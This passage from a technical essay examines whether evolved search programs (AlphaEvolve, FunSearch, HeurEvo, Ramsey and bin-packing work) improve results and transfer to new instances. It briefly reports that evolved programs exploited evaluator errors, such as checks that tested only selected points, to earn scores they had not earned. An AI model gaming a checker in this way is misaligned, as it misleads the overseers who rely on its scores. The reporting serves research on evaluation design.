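| Yiping Wang | 2.635977395 | 0.000114639 |
| ShinkaEvolve, a later program-evolution system | 2.635982839 | 0.000005444 |
| Record holder in August 2026 | 2.635983085 | 0.000000246 |

Each gain is about a twentieth the size of the one before. The table shows how little room for improvement was left. It does not measure how much additional runtime improves answers, because the four efforts used different methods and amounts of computing.

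The record for 27 circles rose by a similarly small amount in 2026. Specht (2026), in *27 circles in a square*, gave the best sum as 2.685350025 on July 23. Less than two weeks later, an agent at the technology company Cognizant had reached 2.685978684, an improvement of 0.023%. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) reports that the old record had stood since 2011. But Packomania's page was offline from 2012 until 11 days before it credited the new packing, so the record's age is weak evidence of how hard people had tried to beat it.

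The agent's solver searches only over the positions of the circles' centers, because it can calculate the best radii exactly for any set of centers. It tests many random layouts and keeps the best result. Cognizant ran every version of the solver 50 times and found that the first version, which cost about $2.48 to produce, could already reach the record. A further $12 of self-improvement raised the success rate per try from 10% to 14%.

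This cuts the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of success from 29 to 20, according to the repeated-tries formula. But the two rates correspond to 5 and 7 successes in 50 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The solver also fell short of the records for larger numbers of circles, which Cognizant thinks may be due to limited computing time.

Gains from rewriting the search shrink too. Sander spent $4.96 on model calls to raise the total over 12 sizes by 0.57, then another $22.76 to raise it by 0.02. The cost per unit of improvement rose about 130-fold. Before any evolution, the solver had already beaten ten records for packings of 101 to 114 circles. Those records were weak, since eight of them were below Packomania's figure for 100 circles, and adding tiny circles to the gaps in that packing would have beaten them.

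Search can be useful even when it isn't evolved. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) reports that an existing general-purpose solver reached 2.93957 for 32 circles, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. This supports the second premise, since searching at runtime produced a better result. It also means a proposer may do well simply by calling a good solver.

### AlphaEvolve's search mode

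AlphaEvolve's search mode is designed to get as much runtime search as possible from each call to a language model. A model call usually takes far more compute than changing one edge of a graph and scoring the result. If each evolved program produced only one graph, the system would need a model call for every candidate, while an ordinary local search could test millions. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this by evolving search programs. The proposer writes a program, and the evaluator runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores the best object it finds. If that object is a new best, later programs can start from it.

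If each program tests a million candidates in 100 seconds, a run with 1,000 programs tests a billion candidates with only 1,000 model calls and about 28 hours of processor time. The evaluator's total time grows in proportion to the number of calls, because every program gets the same amount of time.

Repeated tries can achieve more when each one starts from the best construction so far. Suppose reaching a record takes three improvements, and a program has a 1% chance of finding each one in a given run. A program that has to make all three from scratch in the same run succeeds once in a million runs on average. If the system saves each improvement, it needs about 300 runs on average.

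Georgiev and colleagues found that asking for search programs gave more efficient programs and much better results than asking for constructions directly. This is the most direct support from AlphaEvolve's users for the second premise, but it is not a controlled measurement. They report it in their advice on writing prompts, without giving scores or the number of runs. They did run repeated comparisons for other questions, such as 50 experiments with a cheap language model against 20 with an expensive one.

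When a user switches to search mode, the programs use far more processor time, they can build on earlier constructions, and the prompt also changes. A controlled test would give both approaches the same total budget for model calls and evaluation, and let both start from saved constructions.

### A search program that won a contest

AtCoder Heuristic Contests are programming competitions on optimization problems too hard to solve exactly. Sakana AI reports that its agent, ALE-Agent, won Contest 058, a four-hour contest held on December 14, 2025, against 804 people.

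The problem involved machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on up a hierarchy. A program had to plan 500 steps, choosing which machines to upgrade and when. ALE-Agent's program first generated varied plans with a randomized greedy method. One of its heuristics assigned value to machines that were not yet running, so the greedy method would invest in them early. The program then improved its plan by simulated annealing.

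Some annealing moves were small, such as changing one step or swapping two, while others used the greedy method to rebuild large parts of the plan. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, explained that the main difficulty was choosing which types of machine to invest in. Small changes rarely switch a plan from one investment strategy to another, so a simple local search gets stuck. Sakana AI found in its analysis that the large moves contributed significantly to the final score. The agent also wrote a fast simulator and precomputed tables, which let the program test more plans in the same time.

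The win is evidence that good runtime search can beat strong competitors, but not that search beats fixed rules, because the contest's organizers had also expected a search-based solution and the runner-up also used annealing with large moves. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, thought people still did better on the greedy part. This was the agent's first win, and its overall rating would have placed it 66th among active contestants.

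Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* lists 848,373,282 points for ALE-Agent, less than 0.1% above the best human's 847,674,723. The best of 25,600 programs that the language model gpt-oss-120b wrote independently scored 772,429,752. The same model reached 848,414,228 with TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training the model on the problem as it works. Here too, a large number of unguided tries fell well short of guided ones, though each try was a whole program, so this comparison concerns the outer search.

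During the contest, ALE-Agent's own search made 4,773 calls to two language models and cost about $1,300 in total. The program the agent submitted needs no language model to run.

### Dividing the runtime budget

If every search method slows down eventually, a program may do better by switching methods partway through. HeurEvo, the system that Wu and colleagues developed, evolves the order of the methods and the time each one gets. This is one of its plans for the traveling salesman problem, with 120 seconds per instance:

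| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Build several tours with simple constructive rules | 9 s |
| Improve them by local search, restarting when progress stops | 20 s |
| Use Gurobi to look for a better tour among a limited set of promising links | 32 s |
| Repeatedly remove part of the tour and have Gurobi reconnect it | 42 s |
| Continue with whichever method has worked best on this instance | Remaining time |

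The first four stages take 103 seconds, which leaves at most 17 seconds for the last. The methods that need little compute come first because they quickly improve a poor starting point. Gurobi is slower, but it can make changes that a local search would miss. The last stage adapts to the instance by using the program's own results to set how the remaining time is used.

One language-model agent writes the plan and another turns it into code. The coding agent can adjust the time for each stage but must keep the stages in order. When the code stops improving, the planning agent can add, remove, replace or reorder stages.

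On test instances from 11 types of problem, HeurEvo's programs found answers in two minutes that were on average 1.45% better than those Gurobi found in 48 hours. They did better on seven types. Job-shop scheduling, where their answers were 5.52% better, accounts for about a third of the average gain. Gurobi is a general-purpose solver, and HeurEvo's programs could call it on small parts of a problem, so the comparison mostly shows the value of directing a solver rather than replacing one.

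Wu and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed plan, in which only the code could change. Its test answers were on average 0.25% worse than Gurobi's, so revising the plan and its components made a difference of about 1.7 percentage points. This comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the time, because the fixed-plan version could still adjust the seconds for each stage. The validation results are less reliable than the test results because HeurEvo's published validation gaps are probably wrong. They are identical to its training gaps on all 11 problem types.

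### When extra runtime helps

Runtime search needs candidates that are quick to check. If a check takes a tenth of a millisecond, a program can try a million candidates in 100 seconds. If it takes ten seconds, the program can try only ten, and a careful constructive rule may be the better choice. *RadonBench* (2026) limits the number of checks instead of the time. Each evolved program looks for sets of points with particular geometric properties and may call the main checking function at most 1,000 times. Independent tries have an even chance of at least one success within that limit if each has a success rate of about 0.07%.

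Some answers cannot be checked at runtime. In one task used by Liang and colleagues, a program must decide whether two product listings describe the same item. The evaluator knows the right answer, but the program does not, so it cannot try both answers and keep the correct one. It can still spend time training on labeled examples, which may improve its guesses.

The check also has to be accurate, because a search that makes millions of tries will find the check's errors. Suppose one candidate in a billion is a real improvement, and the check wrongly accepts one in ten million. The search will find about 100 false improvements for every real one. Georgiev and colleagues saw programs exploit such errors, for example when the evaluator tested only selected points to decide whether a function was positive. Sander used a checker that shared no code with the solver and allowed no overlap between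 circles, however small.

Finally, the evaluator must give no credit for finishing early. On one instance of the orienteering problem, which asks for the most valuable set of stops within a travel limit, a program from the rival system AdaEvolve sat idle after 52.2 of its 120 seconds. Its evaluator gave no such credit, so the program could have used the remaining 67.8 seconds to improve its answer without penalty. Across the test instances for this problem, AdaEvolve's answers were 21.75% worse than Gurobi's, while HeurEvo's were 1.94% better. Idle time may explain only part of that difference, because the two programs also used different methods.

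A proposer may leave time unused for reasons unrelated to the score. In one group of runs, Liang and colleagues gave the agent a value statement with an instruction to take no more than its share of a machine or budget, even when nothing enforced the limit. Those agents' solvers averaged 78,627 points in the game 2048, compared with 126,177 for agents without a value statement. The statement also included instructions to write code that people could follow and to use one rule that covered every case, so the experiment does not show which instruction lowered the scores. In circle packing, agents with this statement did better than those without one.

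## Whether embedded search works on new instances

The third premise is that a search that works on the instances used for selection also works on others. The usual reason for expecting this is that a search adapts to each instance. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turns this reason into a small mathematical model. The paper is about neural networks that acquire a search procedure during training, but the same arithmetic applies to evolved programs.

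### Tuning in advance or searching at runtime

The model measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of possibilities, so picking the best of eight options takes three bits. Program evolution has P bits, which it can use to tune the program's fixed behavior or to build a search into the program. Building a search that supplies x bits on each instance takes f(x) bits, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning.

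Suppose there are N types of instance, and each needs completely different behavior. Evolution then has to divide the tuning among them, so each type gets (P − f(x))/N bits. The search runs on one instance at a time, so it puts all x of its bits into that instance. The total for each instance is

(P − f(x))/N + x.

The model assumes that evolution finds the x that makes this total largest, without spending more than P on the search.

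One more bit of runtime search requires f′(x) bits, the slope of f at x, but takes only f′(x)/N bits from each type's tuning. It is worth adding as long as f′(x) is less than N, so adding search becomes more worthwhile as the number of types grows.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If f(x) = x² and P = 100, the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 10, where the search uses up the whole budget:

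| Types of instance (N) | Best x | Total with search | Total with tuning alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Search adds half a bit to a total of 50 when there are two types, and doubles the total when there are 20. Every program in the table does worse on varied instances than on uniform ones, but the drop is smaller for the searching program.

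The difference between tuning and search is greatest on a type of instance that played no part in selection. Tuning for 20 types contributes nothing to a 21st that needs different behavior, while a 10-bit search still contributes 10 bits. Selection on even a single instance could produce a general search program. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where a general path-finding program may be shorter than a list of every turn. If selection favors short programs, it may pick one that can solve any maze.

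Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its main assumptions are that every type needs its own policy, or way of behaving, and that building a search takes about the same effort however many types there are. It also assumes that computing time at runtime does not limit x, although they note that in practice it will.

### Rules that many types can share

Online bin packing is a test of whether every type of instance needs its own policy. Sim and colleagues compared five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They counted the bins each rule used beyond a lower bound, which is the total item size divided by bin capacity.

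One of the evolved rules, which they call FSW, came from FunSearch. It evolved on lists whose item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which in this case meant mostly medium-sized items averaging about 40% of a bin. On new lists from the same distribution, it did much better than Best Fit. On the benchmark datasets, it did far worse:

| Test instances | Best Fit | FSW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same distribution, 1,000 items | 4.63% | 3.66% |
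| Same distribution, 5,000 items | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Same distribution, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.37% |
| Average over the benchmark suite | 5.85% | 113.21% |

FSW's excess of 113% means that it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. Its excess was almost 20 times Best Fit's. FSW was the worst of the ten rules on all 12 datasets, including one that also used a Weibull distribution but with different settings.

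Best Fit ranked first overall. The evolved rules varied a lot. Another rule from FunSearch came second and was close to Best Fit on most datasets, and a third beat all the others on one dataset. Sim and colleagues also generated 900 new instances by rearranging items of sizes 20 to 100, the range on which two of the evolved rules had been trained. Those two came within 1% of the best result more often than Best Fit did. They performed well on new orderings of familiar sizes, but their tuning mostly did not help when the sizes changed.

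All ten rules place each item once and never compare alternative packings. The benchmark therefore shows that a fixed rule can lose its advantage when the instances change. Sim and colleagues did not test a runtime search, so their results are not evidence of whether one would keep its advantage.

The results count against the model's assumption about policies. Best Fit is a single policy, and it came first across 12 datasets. Most of what makes a packing rule work seems to be common to all the datasets, and only the last few percent depend on the distribution.

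The formula can account for tuning that helps on every type. Suppose that 20 of the 100 bits are shared in this way and the other 80 are divided among 20 types. Tuning alone then gives 20 + 80/20 = 24 bits. Using the 80 bits for search instead gives 20 + √80, or about 28.9. Search still adds about five bits, but this raises the total by 21%, whereas in the original model it doubled the total. If one policy served all 20 types perfectly, N would in effect be 1, and search would add almost nothing.

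Sim and colleagues also adjusted the constants in the evolved rules, which changed the average excess by at most 2.5%. They suggest that no amount of tuning could overcome the rules' specialization. But they tuned each rule on lists like the ones it had evolved on, so the experiment did not test whether tuning for a new distribution would help.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tuned for new distributions. They began with the FunSearch rule that came second in the benchmark, a list of 11 conditions evolved for bins of capacity 150 and items with sizes between 20 and 100. They found that the list reduces to two thresholds. The rule puts an item in a bin where it would leave at most 7 units free, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary.

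The rule works because no item is smaller than 20. Putting an item of 50 into a bin with 60 units left would waste the last 10, since nothing else could fit there. The rule keeps that space for an item that fits better. This helps only if enough items are still to come, and on lists of fewer than about 90 items the rule did worse than Best Fit.

Herrmann and Pallez then made the two thresholds adjustable. With thresholds of 5 and 24, the simplified rule did 2.71% better than Best Fit on the original distribution and 0.71% better than the evolved rule. A variant with thresholds of 1 and 21 did 3.39% better than Best Fit on the Weibull distribution and slightly better than FSW. When they chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, the best variant beat every evolved and hand-designed rule in their comparison. With fixed thresholds, the rule was as specialized as the evolved ones.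 They tested only uniform and Weibull distributions, and the rule still depends on long lists with few small items.

The form of the rule therefore carried over to other distributions, but its numbers did not. All the tuning took a few minutes on a laptop, so a program might be able to do it at runtime by estimating the distribution from the items that have already arrived, then trying different thresholds on simulated lists. This would be a search over rules rather than packings, and neither research group tested it. Choosing from a portfolio of specialized rules is another possible remedy.

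### A new search for every Ramsey number

The model also assumes that one search can work on every type of instance. The strongest evidence against this is in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, where Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs for Ramsey numbers.

The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph on n vertices contains either r vertices that are all connected to each other or s vertices with no connections among them. For example, R(3, 3) is 6. Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Five people are not enough, because they could sit around a table and each know only their two neighbors. A graph on n vertices that avoids both patterns proves that R(r, s) is at least n + 1, so researchers look for the largest such graph.

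Nagda and colleagues raised nine of these lower bounds, five of them by one and the other four by three to six. They also matched the best known bound in many other cases. They ran AlphaEvolve separately for each case, and each run produced its own search program.

A program in these runs returns two graphs, and the evaluator scores it as follows:

- The main graph must avoid both patterns. If it doesn't, the program scores −1.
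- A valid graph earns one point per vertex. The evaluator doubles this if the graph is as large as the record and quadruples it if the graph is larger.
- The second graph must be larger than the first and may contain some forbidden patterns. It earns up to half a point, depending on how few it has compared with a random graph of the same size.

For R(4, 13), the old bound of 138 came from a graph with 137 vertices. A valid graph with 136 vertices earns 136 points, one with 137 earns 274, and one with 138 earns 552. A program's second graph adds at most half a point, so it can never make up for a missing vertex in the main graph. It only affects the ranking of programs whose main graphs are equally large, by giving them credit for coming close to the next size.

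The last few steps add very little to the score. A random graph with 139 vertices contains about 233,000 forbidden patterns on average, nearly all of them groups of four connected vertices. Removing the last 100 therefore raises the score by only about 0.0002, which is still enough if selection is by rank.

The program that improved R(4, 13) starts with a graph from number theory. Its vertices are the numbers from 0 to 126, and an edge joins two of them if their difference is a cube modulo 127. The program then adds one vertex at a time, copying the connections of an existing vertex, flipping 5–15% of them, and repairing the forbidden patterns that result.

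The program makes the repairs by tabu search, a local search that temporarily blocks reversing recent changes so that it doesn't keep revisiting the same graphs. It keeps a list of every forbidden pattern in the graph and updates the list after each flip. To choose a flip, it ranks the options by a quick estimate based on shared neighbors, then calculates the exact effect of the best few. After 500 steps without improvement, it makes several random flips and continues from there.

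The program for R(4, 14) instead considers only circulant graphs, in which the vertices form a circle and whether two vertices are connected depends only on how far apart they are. It groups the possible distances and tests combinations of groups, never adding a vertex to an existing graph. For R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), the language model wrote out the known graphs from memory, so those programs could not solve any other case.

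Nagda and colleagues report that the programs' success did not seem to transfer between cases, even with reasonably long runs. They do not give scores for these trials or say how close the programs came. The scoring would lead one to expect this result, because each run used a single pair (r, s) and a program's score did not depend on whether it worked on any other.

In the toy model, if evolution has to build a separate search for each of the N types of instance, the searches together use N times x² bits, and the total for each instance becomes 100/N − x² + x. The best x is then half a bit for any number of types up to 400, so variety among instances no longer favors search. Search adds only a quarter of a bit to the total.

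In *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, Cremer (2026) had more success using one set of tools on two cases. An AI coding agent wrote the search code under his guidance, without a program-evolution loop. Starting from published graphs, the code raised the lower bound for R(6, 8) from 134 to 135 and for R(8, 10) from 343 to 345.

Cremer's method also adds a copy of an existing vertex and repairs the forbidden patterns. For R(8, 10), the first copy created 10,146 forbidden patterns, and the search removed them all in about half an hour. For R(6, 8), the copy created only 281, but the last few were harder to remove. Breaking one pattern often creates several others, so the code spends part of its time on "preparation", changing other edges until breaking the remaining patterns creates fewer new ones. When repair stalled, the code changed a small region of the graph and started repairing again.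 Cremer adapted this step from the winning entry in a contest about packing Christmas trees.

The same general approach worked on two Ramsey numbers, and one of its ideas came from a different kind of problem, but two successes are too few to show how widely it works. The searches used somewhat different moves, and each started from a graph that earlier researchers had found for that case. The old R(8, 10) record may have been easy to beat, since the language model GPT-6 Pro improved it in three separate sessions from a one-sentence prompt.

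### Evolving on several cases at once

Selection can favor programs that work on new instances if the evaluator tests them on more than one case. Georgiev and colleagues got significantly better results from AlphaEvolve when they evolved programs on related problems in a single experiment.

Georgiev and colleagues give the example of placing n points to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest. For four points in the plane, the best arrangement is a square, where the ratio is √2. They tested several combinations of point count and dimension in one experiment because they expected a search that worked well for one combination to work for others. In a few hours, AlphaEvolve matched the best known results for most combinations and improved on two, 16 points in the plane and 14 points in three dimensions.

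This is compatible with the Ramsey result because the two tests differed. Nagda and colleagues tested programs on a different case from the one they had evolved on, while Georgiev and colleagues measured programs on the same several cases used to select them. The result from Georgiev and colleagues shows that related problems can share a search, but it doesn't test that search on new instances. They also don't report what separate runs with the same total budget would have achieved.

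Programs can still search at runtime when they are selected on a wide range of problem sizes. The Thomson problem asks how to place N electrons on a sphere to minimize their total energy. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked for short, fast programs and averaged their scores over 21 sizes, from 4 to 500 electrons. Most of the resulting programs spread the electrons evenly over the sphere and then improved their positions in a few steps, although the evaluator would have accepted a plain formula.

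The best test on new instances comes from SAT solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes an AI system that rewrites entire solvers, starting from five that had entered the 2024 SAT Competition. The system's only feedback was how well its solvers did on the 2024 benchmarks. A family of these solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition.

This supports the third premise, because the solvers search at runtime and the improvement was not limited to the formulas used for selection. It is weaker evidence about where a general search comes from, because the AI system started with solvers that people had already built to handle a wide range of formulas, whereas AlphaEvolve's Ramsey runs started with a program that returned an empty graph. Most leading solvers share a method called conflict-driven clause learning, which people developed over many years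 and which works on any formula. It backtracks from a dead end and adds a clause that prevents the program from reaching it again.

### Limits on runtime computing

A search may also fail on a new instance because it runs out of time. In the toy model, this limit caps x. Picking the best of 1,000 random candidates supplies about 10 bits and the best of a million about 20, so each extra bit takes twice as many tries. If slow checks limit a program to ten tries, the search supplies only 3.3 bits. With 20 types of instance, the total is then 7.8 bits, which is less than the 10 an unlimited search would give but more than the 5 from tuning alone.

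Guidance can make each check much more informative. In the 40-switch example, a program that learned from each check how many switches were correct gained 40 bits in at most 41 checks.

A search can often test fewer changes in the same amount of time as instances grow. Nagda and colleagues note that counting forbidden patterns was not a bottleneck because their graphs were relatively small. One of Cremer's checking programs took 0.03 seconds on his 134-vertex graph for R(6, 8) and 4.8 seconds on a 344-vertex graph for R(8, 10). A search that repeated this check after every change could test more than 3,000 changes in 100 seconds on the smaller graph, but only about 20 on the larger one. Cremer's search avoids repeating the full check by updating its list of patterns after each change.

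A program can fail on larger instances because it runs out of time, even if its search method is sound. Testing it under the original time limit shows whether it transfers under that limit, but researchers would also need to give it more time to find out whether the method itself still works.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) credits the no-free-lunch theorem to Wolpert and Macready. For finite sets of candidates and possible scores, the theorem shows that all search algorithms that never check the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. People sometimes cite it as proof that no search method can work in general, but it only covers this average.

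For example, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, giving eight possible assignments of scores. A program that checks A first finds a 1 in four of them. In the other four, A scores 0, and checking either B or C next finds a 1 in two of those. Two checks therefore find a 1 in six of the eight assignments, whatever order the program uses. Learning A's score doesn't help the program choose between B and C, because every combination of their scores is equally common.

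Real problems rarely meet the conditions under which all search algorithms perform equally. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states these conditions exactly, in a sharper version of the theorem. Given a set of possible assignments of scores to candidates, every assignment must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any assignment's scores among the candidates produces an assignment that is also in the set.

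The set of traveling salesman instances is not closed under permutation. Ten cities have 181,440 possible tours but only 45 distances between them, and those distances determine the length of every tour. Shuffling the lengths among the tours would almost never give a result that any set of distances could produce. Tours that share most of their links also tend to have similar lengths. Local search relies on this pattern, and shuffling destroys it. Igel and Toussaint argue in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

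Other results are positive. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) confirms that no local search can beat blind search on a class that is closed under permutation, but it also gives a condition under which local search does beat blind search. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that, apart from a few extreme cases, there is no no-free-lunch theorem for functions of real numbers.

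The theorem implies that no search can be better than all others on every conceivable problem. If an evolved search does well, it must be using some regularity in its instances, and it has no guaranteed advantage on instances without that regularity. The theorem does not imply that the search will fail on new instances of the same problem, or that it does no better than guessing. It assumes that a program learns about an instance only by scoring candidate solutions, whereas an evolved program can read the instance itself, such as the distances between cities or the sizes of items.

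### Method and guidance

Whether an evolved search transfers depends on which part of it one means. The method is the procedure for producing and comparing candidates, such as tabu search. The guidance includes the starting point, the choice of changes to try, and any constants or stored answers. These are examples from three evolved programs or groups of programs:

| Problem | Method | Guidance for particular cases |
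| --- | --- | --- |
| R(4, 13) | Add a vertex, then repair the graph by tabu search | Starting graph based on cubes modulo 127 |
| R(4, 14) | Test combinations of distances in circulant graphs | When sampling, only 24 to 48 connections per vertex |
| Tammes problem | Improve the positions of points numerically | Separate treatment of certain small numbers of points |

The Tammes problem is to place N points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. Georgiev and colleagues found that the evolved programs often checked whether N was one of several small numbers, then used a general optimization procedure. For any N not on the list, the special cases don't help, but the general procedure can still run. AlphaEvolve's best answers matched the known optimum for 3, 7 and 12 points and came within 0.07% of the best known result for 200.

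Nagda and colleagues tested whether whole programs transfer, without testing the search method and its guidance separately. If the R(4, 13) program fails on R(4, 16), the cause may be its starting graph, and the failure would then be weak evidence against tabu search. Their comparison of starting points suggests that guidance matters more in harder cases. Random starting graphs were enough for some small cases, such as R(3, 5) and R(4, 5), but all nine programs that set new records used more structured graphs.

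A better test would keep the method and adjust the guidance for the new case within a fixed budget. Researchers could then compare the result with the unchanged program and with a program evolved from scratch within the same budget. Cremer's work is an informal version of this test, since he kept most of the tools and changed the starting graph. Herrmann and Pallez did something similar for a fixed rule, keeping its form and changing its two thresholds.

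In the toy model, evolution builds a method that transfers only once, but it must build guidance that does not transfer again for each type of instance. Suppose x bits of runtime search take x² bits of selection to build and another x²/10 to adjust for each type. With 20 types, the best program uses 3.3 bits of runtime search and reaches a total of 6.7 bits, compared with 5 from tuning alone and 10 from a search that needed no adjustment.

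The amount of work that has to be repeated for each new instance varies widely between problems. Herrmann and Pallez could adjust their packing rule to several distributions within minutes, while Nagda and colleagues started from an empty graph for every Ramsey number.

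## Whether selection or the language model puts the search there

The fourth premise is that program evolution can produce programs that search. Language models easily satisfy this premise if the template lets them write the whole algorithm. But if the model would have written a search anyway, finding searches among the surviving programs is not evidence that selection favored them.

### Why half a search is no use

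The greedy rule's answer for the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 is off by 4. Turning the rule into a local search takes two additions: code that swaps a pair of numbers, and code that compares the results and keeps the best. A program with only the first addition swaps a random pair and returns the result. Over the six possible swaps, it is off by 5.7 on average, which is worse than the plain rule. A program with only the second addition has nothing to compare and is still off by 4, so only a program with both reaches 0.

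Suppose a random edit produces each addition once in 10,000 tries. Getting both in the same edit then takes 100 million tries on average. Getting them one at a time would be much faster, but only if a program with just one of them survives. A program that only swaps at random scores lower than its parent. A program that only makes the comparison scores the same as its parent, and a tie-break that prefers shorter programs, like FunSearch's, favors the parent.

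*Evolution through Large Models* (2022), an early paper on using language models to edit evolving programs, measured a similar difficulty by putting bugs in a working function and allowing a single edit to fix them all. Genetic programming, an older method that changes code without regard to what the code does, became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs rose. With five bugs, none of its 100,000 edits fixed them all. The paper compared genetic programming with a small language model for editing code, which can make several related changes at once.

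*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) ran program evolution without a language model for 100,000 iterations on a game of tag between cars. On a 625-cell map of program variety, the pursuers' programs filled four cells and the evaders' filled two. The map is based on the text of the code, so the result is evidence that the programs varied little, but it does not directly test whether any of them searched.

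A language model can write both halves of a search in one edit, or call a library that contains one. FunSearch typically evolves 10 to 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds. The swap search above would fit in about ten lines, so length is not the only obstacle. In FunSearch's greedy templates, the evolved function only scores the next step, so a search inside it cannot return a complete answer. AlphaEvolve also allows slower programs. Georgiev and colleagues list a limit of about 20 minutes on one processor for FunSearch's evaluations, while AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many.

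### Four sources of search

A surviving program may search because selection favored searching, because the proposer already knew how to write a search, because the prompt asked for one, or because the template supplied it. Each source should leave different evidence:

| Source | Expected evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Selection | Searches are more common among survivors than among first drafts |
| Proposer | First drafts already search, before any program has a score |
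| Prompt | Searches become rarer when the wording changes |
| Template | Every program searches, whatever its score |

The two sources can also combine, with the language model writing some programs that search and selection making them more common. Suppose 30% of first drafts search, and every draft that searches beats every draft that uses a rule. The best of ten independent drafts will then be one that searches 97% of the time. If only 1% of drafts search, this happens less than 10% of the time.

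The **template** is the easiest source to identify, because anyone can read its fixed code. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) describes a greedy template that sorts numbers into classes, where only the rule for which class to try first evolves. The bin-packing template that Ke and colleagues used is also greedy. Their prompt asked for rules based on ratios instead of fixed thresholds, which may partly explain how well the rules transferred.

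A better language model can raise scores even when the template already determines whether the program searches. In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models with constructive, ant colony and guided local search templates, each on a different problem. Stronger models generally evolved better functions.

**Prompt.** AlphaEvolve's search mode explicitly asks for a search, but prompts can also suggest one indirectly. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing calls the optimization routine critically important and names SLSQP, a ready-made numerical optimizer. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) ran ShinkaEvolve three times each with this prompt and a minimal one. All three runs with the default prompt reached the best packing from the original ShinkaEvolve work, compared with one of the three runs with the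 minimal prompt.

With only six runs, a split this favorable to the default prompt would occur by chance one time in five. The default prompt also included the best known score and hints about the layout, which may have helped instead of the mention of an optimizer. A target alone can make a large difference. In a problem about small sets of points in a finite plane, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only what size was achievable, and it immediately found much smaller sets than before.

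Gideoni and colleagues also tested two methods that ignore scores when choosing which programs to build on. One asks the model for independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random sample of earlier programs that ran successfully. With a budget of $20 per problem, the independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the random-sample method did so on six. In packing 26 circles, the best independent program reached a sum of radii of 2.632, compared with ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598.

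A good proposer can therefore write competitive programs without selection among parents. But both methods still return the best program at the end, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The results also don't include how many drafts searched at runtime.

A model's default approach depends on the problem. For the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping, models often wrote out the positions directly. In 11 dimensions, both simple methods reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a larger budget and more expert knowledge.

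*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods for choosing parents and dividing the budget in the outer loop. It tested them on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No method was reliably best, and elaborate ones modeled on OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler ones. The details of parent selection therefore seem to matter less than the methods' designers assumed. But the baseline always rewrote the best program so far, which is very strong selection, so the results don't show that selection is unimportant.

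Keeping the best program can matter a lot. When Zhu and colleagues stopped their system from doing so, the average gap on 50-city traveling salesman problems rose from 10.00% to 14.56%. They ran this test with a weak model, GPT-4.1-nano. The template was constructive, so the loss had nothing to do with runtime search.

In some newer systems, selection and the proposer are harder to separate. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model while it works on a problem, so the results so far can change what the proposer tends to write. One of the resulting programs, which packs shapes made of small squares, adds simulated annealing and timed restarts to a constructive approach from an existing human-written solver.

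### Letting the model write the whole solver

A2DEPT, the system developed by Chen and colleagues, gives the most detailed evidence of what happens when a model can write complete solvers. Each run makes 500 model calls. A program's fitness comes from 16 synthetic instances of four sizes, and it has 120 seconds for the whole set, or 7.5 seconds per instance on average. The main tests cover four standard problems:

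- **Facility location:** choose which facilities to open and which customers each one serves.
- **Vehicle routing:** plan delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity.
- **Flexible job-shop scheduling:** assign operations to machines and order them so that all the work finishes as early as possible.
- **Independent set:** find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two connected.

The model first analyzes the problem, proposes several strategies and turns them into programs. In later rounds it tunes single functions, rewrites the main routine or merges two programs. If a rewritten routine calls functions that don't exist yet, the system prompts the model to write them. A complete search can therefore enter the population as one new program.

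Chen and colleagues also ran EoH, the older system that Ke and colleagues used for comparison, in three setups. These are average gaps over three runs with the model DeepSeek V3.2:

| Problem | EoH, constructive template | EoH, local search template | EoH, whole solver | A2DEPT, whole solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facility location | 18.48% | 17.39% | 16.51% | 11.46% |
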